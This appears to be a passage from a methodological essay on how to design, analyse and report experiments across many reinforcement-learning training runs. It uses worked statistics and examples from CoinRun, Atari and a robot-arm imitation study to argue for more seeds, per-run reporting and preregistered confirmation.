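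Researchers can save runs by training in stages and stopping once the answer is clear. Someone testing whether a finding holds in at least 90% of runs could plan 29 runs and stop at the first exception. If the finding actually held in half of runs, testing would stop after two runs on average.

Changing the plan after seeing an exception weakens the guarantee. Suppose a researcher sees one exception in the first 29 runs and extends the study to 46, the number that allows for one. If the true prevalence were exactly 90%, the chance of wrongly declaring success at either stage would be 7.2%, not 5%. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the stages and thresholds in advance. *StructRL* (2026), which presents a method that learns from a graph of past experience, recorded the seeds, conditions and decision rule for each block of experiments before running it. It also stored a digital fingerprint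 of each plan file to reveal later edits, and disclosed one addition made after the first ten runs had started but before any results had been evaluated.

Prior information can also replace some runs. In a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely, $n$ matching runs give a 95% probability that the prevalence is above

$$0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

This starting assumption has the same effect as one extra run, so it raises the figure for three runs from 37% to 47%. If ten earlier runs of a closely related setup all showed the finding, and a researcher gave them the same weight as new runs, the figure after three new runs would be about 81%.

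How much weight earlier runs deserve depends on how similar their setup is to the new one. In the maze, just replacing textured backgrounds with black ones changed how many agents preferred a red line to a yellow gem. Counting the textured-maze runs in full would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about the black maze. It is safer to give earlier runs less weight and report how much the conclusion depends on them.

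If only one run is possible, the best option is to make a claim that one run can support. Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing training, changing one part of the algorithm, training briefly, measuring the effect and then restoring the original state. Repeating this with different changes shows what each one does at that point in that run. The experiment can establish cause and effect within one agent, but not how common the effect is across training runs.

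### If the deployed checkpoint is the target

A developer might object that studying other training runs doesn't matter for safety, because people will use only one checkpoint and the other networks won't be deployed. On this view, a developer who wants to know whether a robot will hit a pedestrian should spend the budget on testing that robot.

For claims about that checkpoint, the objection is correct. There is nothing to sample, because the developer already has the entire population of one.

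But developers rarely keep a checkpoint for long. Avery and colleagues point out that each time developers retrain or update an agent, they draw a new policy from the distribution that the training setup produces. Other software may depend on the old agent's behaviour, as in Avery and colleagues' example of a program that controls a self-driving car's turn signals based on how the driving agent acts. An explanation such as "the car stops because of the stop sign" may be true of the current agent but false of its replacement.

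Treating every update as a new draw probably overstates the risk when training continues from the old weights, because the new network inherits much of the old one. KataGo kept its weakness to ring-shaped groups through more than a year of further training. The argument is strongest when developers restart from new random weights, or when they use findings about one model to decide how to test the next. If a dangerous behaviour appeared in ten out of ten earlier runs, they should expect it in the new model and look for it first. A test designed around a behaviour that appeared in only one of the ten will probably find nothing, so they will need a broader search for behaviours specific to the new network.

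## How to analyse and report results from many runs

An experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run produces 10,000 results, but the sample size for a claim about the training setup is still ten. Counting episodes, or pairs of runs, as separate training runs will make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

Suppose that researchers train $R$ runs, test each one for $E$ episodes and average all the results. The variance of that average is

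$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{RE},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the between-run variance and $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$ is the variance between episodes of a single run. More episodes shrink only the second term. More runs shrink both.

Take a behaviour that occurs in about half of all episodes, so that single episodes have a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, and suppose that the true rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 10 points:

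| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2.0 points |

With three runs, testing on a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error, which cannot fall below 5.8 points however many episodes are used. Spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 runs almost halves the standard error.

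Training is usually the expensive part, so some repetition within each run still makes sense. If one run costs as much as $c$ episodes, the best number of episodes per run for a fixed budget is

$$E=\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{c}.$$

With the standard deviations above and a run that costs as much as 2,400 episodes, the best number is about 245 episodes per run. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another run.

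Researchers can get the correct standard error without knowing either variance by calculating one average per run and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by $\sqrt R$. To separate the two sources of variance, they can estimate $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ by subtracting the episode variance, divided by $E$, from the variance of the run averages. If the result is negative, they usually set the estimate to zero.

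The formula assumes that each run uses its own random episodes. If all the runs use the same 50 levels, an unusually easy set raises every run's result, and adding runs doesn't remove the error. A claim about new levels then requires more levels as well.

### Variation within a run and between runs

An average also hides where the variation comes from. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with A2C, PPO and ACKTR, a related algorithm. They used ten seeds for each combination of game and algorithm and had each trained agent play 100 games.

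A2C agents playing Q\*bert typically scored either low or high, and each agent did both. The mean score of 2,425 fell between these two peaks and was among the least common results. In Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the agents' scores, so the difference was between runs. In another case, all ten seeds had similar score distributions, but a small sample of games from each could have made the seeds falsely appear to differ.

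An average over runs is ambiguous for interpretability findings too. Suppose someone retrained the Minecraft agent VPT ten times and the new agents killed the villager in 30% of episodes overall. Every agent might do so in 30% of its episodes, in which case any checkpoint would be suitable for studying the behaviour. Or three agents might always do it and seven never, in which case most checkpoints would not show the behaviour at all. Readers need the results for each run to tell which is true.

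Clary and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the distribution of scores instead of a mean. This takes little extra compute, because it only requires running more games with agents that are already trained.

### Two runs, two raters and seven training sets

Many interpretability results depend on human judgement, which adds a third source of variation. The published data from a 2020 experiment with the platform game CoinRun are enough to separate this source from the other two.

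The researchers trained a PPO agent for about two billion steps on randomly generated levels. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they retrained the agent on a fixed set of 100 levels, the features became much less clear. The new agent seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

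This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that people can generally interpret a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as small visual patterns or whole objects, if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. An agent can memorise a few layouts, but to handle thousands it has to recognise the objects in them, and people can understand such general features more easily. CoinRun randomises only the arrangement of objects, and it has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. The hypothesis would explain why the researchers could interpret the object features but struggled with the layers before and after them.

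To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two of the researchers then judged what share of each agent's eight main features were interpretable, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on:

| Training levels | New levels completed (run 1, run 2) | Run 1, rater A | Run 1, rater B | Run 2, rater A | Run 2, rater B | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
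| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 52.5% | 8.75% | 15% | 3.75% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 22.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% | 6.25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 11.25% | 10% | 15% | 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 45% | 26.25% | 23.75% | 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 90% | 56.25% | 53.75% | 72.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 83.75% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 91.25% | 70% | 96.25% | 77.5% | 84% |

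Using only one run and one rater could have led to the wrong conclusion. Rater A's scores for the first run fell from 52.5% to 11.25% as the number of levels rose from 100 to 1,000, which on its own would suggest that diversity makes features harder to interpret.

An analysis of variance divides the total variation in the 28 ratings among its possible sources:

| Source | Share of the variation |
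|---|---|
| Number of training levels | 87.7% |
| One rater being more generous overall | 1.6% |
| The gap between the raters changing with the number of levels | 3.1% |
| Differences between the two runs at each number of levels | 2.4% |
| Raters disagreeing about how the two runs compare | 5.2% |

The number of training levels has a large effect. All six runs with at least 10,000 levels had an average rating of 63% or more, while none of the six with 1,000 or fewer exceeded 31%.

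The effect of the run is too small to detect. With 100 levels, the first run's average was 21 points above the second's, but most of that gap comes from rater A's single score of 52.5%, and rater B put the two runs only 5 points apart. With 10,000 levels, the raters disagreed about which run was more interpretable. Across the whole experiment, the run averages differed by less than disagreement between raters alone would produce, so the estimated between-run variance is zero.

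The runs may still have differed in how interpretable they were. If the amount of noise was similar at every number of levels, the data are compatible with a between-run standard deviation of up to about 9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. A third rater would have narrowed this range without training more agents.

The researchers called their hypothesis "highly unproven". They noted that the raters could sometimes guess the number of levels, because an agent that has memorised its levels produces smoother value estimates. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which favours results that happen to fit the expected trend. At the lower end, the ratings were only loosely linked to performance on new levels. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, completion rose by 11 points but the mean rating fell by 6.

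Another of their experiments suggests that the hypothesis needs refining. They retrained the agent with randomly generated sprites, which should have made its low-level visual features easier to interpret, but images generated to show what individual neurons respond to were still featureless clouds of colour. They suspect that the agent could solve the game with simple visual shortcuts despite the varied sprites, so diversity may help only when the task requires the agent to deal with it.

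### Later evidence on the diversity hypothesis

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 levels, apparently with ten runs for each number of levels. Performance on new levels improved with more training levels in every environment, which further supports the claim that diversity improves generalisation. Results on the training levels also varied much less between runs when agents trained on more levels. This is a hint that diverse training makes runs more alike, although some of the variation with a single level could be due to some runs training on harder levels than others.

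The claim about interpretability has had less attention. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used saliency maps and other tools to compare five types of CoinRun agent, but all trained on ten levels. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to sort the features of robot policies into those that memorise particular episodes, those that describe the current situation and those that predict what comes next. The proportion of memorising features would be a useful and less subjective measure for testing the hypothesis, but the paper compared existing models and did not vary the diversity of the training data.

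A proper test is feasible, at least on a small scale. *Leveraging weights signals* (Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,000 CoinRun agents whose weights were used to predict how well they would do on new levels. The agents each trained on 20 levels for only 150,000 steps, so they may have trained too little to develop object features. Even 20 longer runs for each number of training levels, rated by several people who could not see the value estimates, would be a large improvement on two runs.

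### Do seeds differ by more than retests?

Two equally good checkpoints can get different results because the test is noisy. Testing the same checkpoint twice measures this noise. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, did this with a cheap robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The arm learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the statistical problem is the same.

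Cowling trained four kinds of policy, mostly with two to four seeds for each amount of data, and tested every model on the same ten arrangements of balls. He tested a checkpoint twice in twelve cases. The two results differed by an average of two successes out of ten, and 40 of the 120 individual outcomes changed, compared with about 44 expected from independent random draws.

To see whether models differ by more than chance, Cowling compared their spread with the spread that independent attempts at one common success rate would produce. If $m$ models have $x_1,\dots,x_m$ successes in $E$ attempts each, and $\bar p$ is their overall success rate, the ratio is

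$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(x_i-E\bar p)^2}{E\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

One way to measure how much models differ is the ratio of the variance in their success counts to the variance expected if they all had the same success rate. A ratio near 1 means that the models vary about as much as chance would predict. For example, four SmolVLA policies, trained with different seeds on 50 demonstrations each, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of ten. Their overall success rate is 52.5% and the ratio is 3.3. An exact test of whether all four have the same success rate gives p = 0.022.

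In this example, the seeds' true success rates have an estimated standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Treating the 40 attempts as independent gives the overall success rate a standard error of 8 points, but calculating it from the spread of the four seeds' success rates gives 14 points.

Combining all amounts of data gives a more cautious picture:

| Policy | Spread between models | Spread between retests of one checkpoint |
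|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.4 (p = 0.16) | Not retested |
| π0.5 | 1.3 (p = 0.25) | 1.4 (p = 0.21) |
| SmolVLA | 1.6 (p = 0.06) | Not retested |
| Diffusion Policy | 3.0 (p = 0.02) | 2.2 (p = 0.07) |

Diffusion Policy shows why it helps to test the same checkpoint more than once. Its results varied 3.0 times as much between models as independent attempts should, but they also varied 2.2 times as much as expected between repeated tests of the same checkpoint. One checkpoint scored 7 out of 10 and then, six days later, 2 out of 10. The testing conditions may have changed between sessions, which would also make different models look less alike. The effect of the seed should therefore be judged by comparing 3.0 with 2.2, because comparing it with 1, the value expected from independent attempts, would make the effect look stronger than the evidence supports.

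Analysing each stage of a task separately can show what the seed affects. With 200 demonstrations, the four SmolVLA seeds failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts (p = 0.001). When they started, their success rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.75). The seed seems to have influenced how much a model copied the motionless opening of the demonstrations, but had no detectable effect on how well the model handled the ball.

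For ACT, one seed did worst or joint worst with four of the five amounts of data. A test for a consistent seed effect gave p = 0.03, but Cowling did not claim one because he had singled out that seed after seeing the results. He also points out that one seed tested ten times has a margin of error of about 25 points, so four such seeds can reveal only very large differences. He detected no effect for ACT or π0.5, so any effect is smaller than that.

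### Pairs of runs are not independent

Comparing attention maps or representations across ten runs produces 45 similarity scores, one for each pair of runs. Each run appears in nine pairs, so one unusual run lowers nine scores at once. The usual standard error formula doesn't apply to the 45 scores because it assumes they are independent.

Suppose the similarity of runs $i$ and $j$ is $\mu+a_i+a_j$, where $a_i$ reflects how typical run $i$ is and has variance $\sigma_a^2$. The average over all pairs among $n$ runs has variance $4\sigma_a^2/n$. Treating the pairs as independent gives $4\sigma_a^2/(n(n-1))$, so the standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 3 for ten runs. If each pair also varies on its own, the underestimate is smaller.

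The remedy is to resample by run:

1. Draw ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats.
2. Keep everything that belongs to a run together, including its episodes, its maps and its comparisons with the other runs drawn.
3. Leave out comparisons of a run with itself, which would count as perfect agreement.
4. Calculate the average similarity and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

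Armstrong and colleagues had 110 pairs formed from 11 language models. They calculated their intervals by resampling the models instead of the pairs, which made the intervals two to three times wider.

Resampling can't make up for a very small sample. Resampling three runs with replacement gives only ten different combinations, and none contains a kind of run that the original three missed. With so few runs, it is better to show all the values. Repeating the analysis with one run left out at a time is also useful, because it shows whether the conclusion depends on a single agent.

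### The lowest p-value a shuffling test can give

Shuffling tests deal with pairs correctly if they shuffle the labels of whole runs, as the similarity test on Atari attention profiles did. They have a different trap. If $b$ of $N$ random shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Beylier and colleagues obtained this value in all four Atari games, so no shuffle matched the real result, but the true p-value could be 0.009 or one in a billion. Two of their figure captions give p < 0.01, which 99 shuffles cannot establish. The equal p-values also don't mean that the effect was equally strong in each game, since all four are at the minimum.

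Researchers can lower the smallest possible p-value by using more shuffles, which takes seconds once they have the attention profiles. With 9,999 shuffles, the minimum is 0.0001. This matters when a study makes many comparisons. For 20 tests, the common Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0025 in each, but 99 shuffles can't produce one below 0.01, however strong the effect.

More shuffles in a permutation test help only if there are enough different ways to assign the runs to groups. Forty agents can be assigned to four groups of ten in more than 10^21 ways. Three runs of each of two algorithms can be assigned in only 20 ways, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.1.

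### Keeping only the best runs

Researchers often train several agents and analyse the one with the highest score. Part of that agent's advantage is usually luck. For PPO in Breakout, Clary and colleagues report a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. If they calculated the standard error from all 1,000 games, scores in single games had a standard deviation of about 100 points, so an agent's average over 100 games has a standard error of about 10. Among ten equally good agents, the best average would be about 15 points above their true mean.

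Choosing by the single highest score is worse, because it favours inconsistent agents. Suppose one agent averages 200 points with a standard deviation of 100, and another averages 220 with a standard deviation of 20. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best of 100 games will be about 450 for the first agent and 270 for the second, so the agent with the lower average will be chosen.

Testing the chosen agent on new games removes the bias from its score but doesn't make the agent typical of its training setup. The best agents may have succeeded because they work differently from the rest. If a study trains 30 agents, analyses only the ten best and finds a mechanism in nine of them, the mechanism could be present in anywhere from 9 to 29 of the 30.

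The safest approach is to analyse every run. If the question concerns only competent agents, researchers should set a minimum score before training, include every run that reaches it and report how many do not.

### Repeating the wrong seed

A paper can report "five seeds" but cover only one training run if all five are analysis seeds, as they were in Armstrong and colleagues' study. Analysis seeds test the tool, but they don't show whether newly trained models would give the same results.

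The variance formula also shows this if $K$ repetitions of the analysis replace the $E$ episodes, and the variance that the tool causes replaces the episode variance. If $R=1$, the between-run term keeps its full size for any $K$.

Researchers should repeat both the training and the analysis. With ten agents and five analysis seeds per agent, they would apply the tool 50 times, average the five results for each agent and treat the ten averages as the data. The spread among each agent's five results shows how reliable the tool is. Researchers should report both the number of training runs and the number of analyses per run, for example "ten training runs, five probes per run", because "50 seeds" would wrongly suggest 50 training runs.

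### A confirmation protocol

These remedies fit into a simple procedure, which one of the CoinRun results can illustrate. The researchers changed the original agent's weights to remove the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. If $v$ is the feature's direction in the layer's activations, the edit multiplies the activations by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\|v\|^2}$$

before they reach the next layer, which deletes the part that lies along $v$. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and failures caused by enemies hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the feature matters in that agent. To find out whether PPO generally produces such a feature in CoinRun, researchers could proceed as follows:

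1. **Form the hypothesis on one run.** They can explore this agent freely and try as many ideas as they like. It doesn't count towards the final result.
2. **Fix the test.** Before analysing any other agent, they write down the number of new runs, which checkpoint they will use, which runs they will exclude, how they will find the matching feature and what result will count as a success. They might require the edit to raise buzzsaw failures at least tenfold while other failures less than double.
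3. **Measure the chance baseline.** They apply exactly the same procedure where no real match should exist, for example after shuffling the labels that say where the buzzsaws are.
4. **Confirm on fresh runs.** They train new agents with new seeds and apply the test without adjusting it.
5. **Report every run.** They publish the result for each seed, including failures and exclusions, along with the matching rule, the baseline and an interval for the prevalence.

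The matching rule needs particular care because a feature can appear in any channel. The relevant CoinRun layer has 32. Suppose that an unrelated channel has a 5% chance of passing as a buzzsaw detector. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1-0.95^{32}\approx 81\%.$$

About four in five agents would then seem to have the feature even if none did. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per agent would require a threshold of about 0.16% for each channel. A simpler solution is to choose the best-matching channel on one set of levels and test only that channel on another set.

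The baseline must also include the search for the best-matching channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed part of this procedure when they checked four more Sokoban agents. For a full confirmation, they would also have needed to repeat the editing experiments in the new networks and compare the results with a chance baseline.

If the rule fails the test on the fresh runs, the researchers may notice that a slightly different rule would have passed. That rule is a new hypothesis, and they need another set of runs to test it.

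### A score for agreement between seeds

In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposed a more general measure of stability. It applies an interpretability method $K$ times with different seeds and compares the resulting sets of features or mechanisms, $\mathcal F_1,\dots,\mathcal F_K$:

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Align}(\mathcal F_i,\mathcal F_j).$$

Align can be any measure of how similar two sets are. For sparse autoencoders, it could match each feature in one set to the best available one in the other, then average the similarity of the pairs. The accompanying advice is to separate findings that recur with every seed from those that depend on the seed, and to report both.

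The score is defined over runs of the interpretability method with different seeds, so it measures the stability of the method. Researchers can adapt it by training $K$ agents and letting $\mathcal F_i$ be the features found in agent $i$. They would still need to repeat the method with different seeds on each agent to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

An average of pairwise similarity scores can hide groups of agents that use different mechanisms. If five of ten agents use one mechanism and the other five use another, 20 of the 45 pairs agree and the average is 0.44. Ten agents that each share 44% of their features with every other agent would have the same average. A table of all the pairwise scores would show the two groups.

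The formula also has no chance baseline. The survey does recommend baselines such as random directions elsewhere in its evaluation procedure, and researchers could build one into the score. If $S$ is the observed agreement and $S_0$ is the agreement that unrelated features would reach by chance, then

$$\frac{S-S_0}{1-S_0}$$

is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A score of 0.44 with a chance level of 0.33 becomes only 0.17. Resampling by run would provide the missing confidence interval.

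The score measures how much agents agree overall, whereas the confirmation protocol tests a specific hypothesis. Overall agreement can be low even when one important mechanism recurs in every agent, and it can be high because the agents share many features that don't affect their behaviour. The survey therefore treats causal tests as a separate requirement. Because the score needs no prior hypothesis, researchers could calculate it on a first batch of agents, pick out the features that seem to recur, and then test those features on a second batch.
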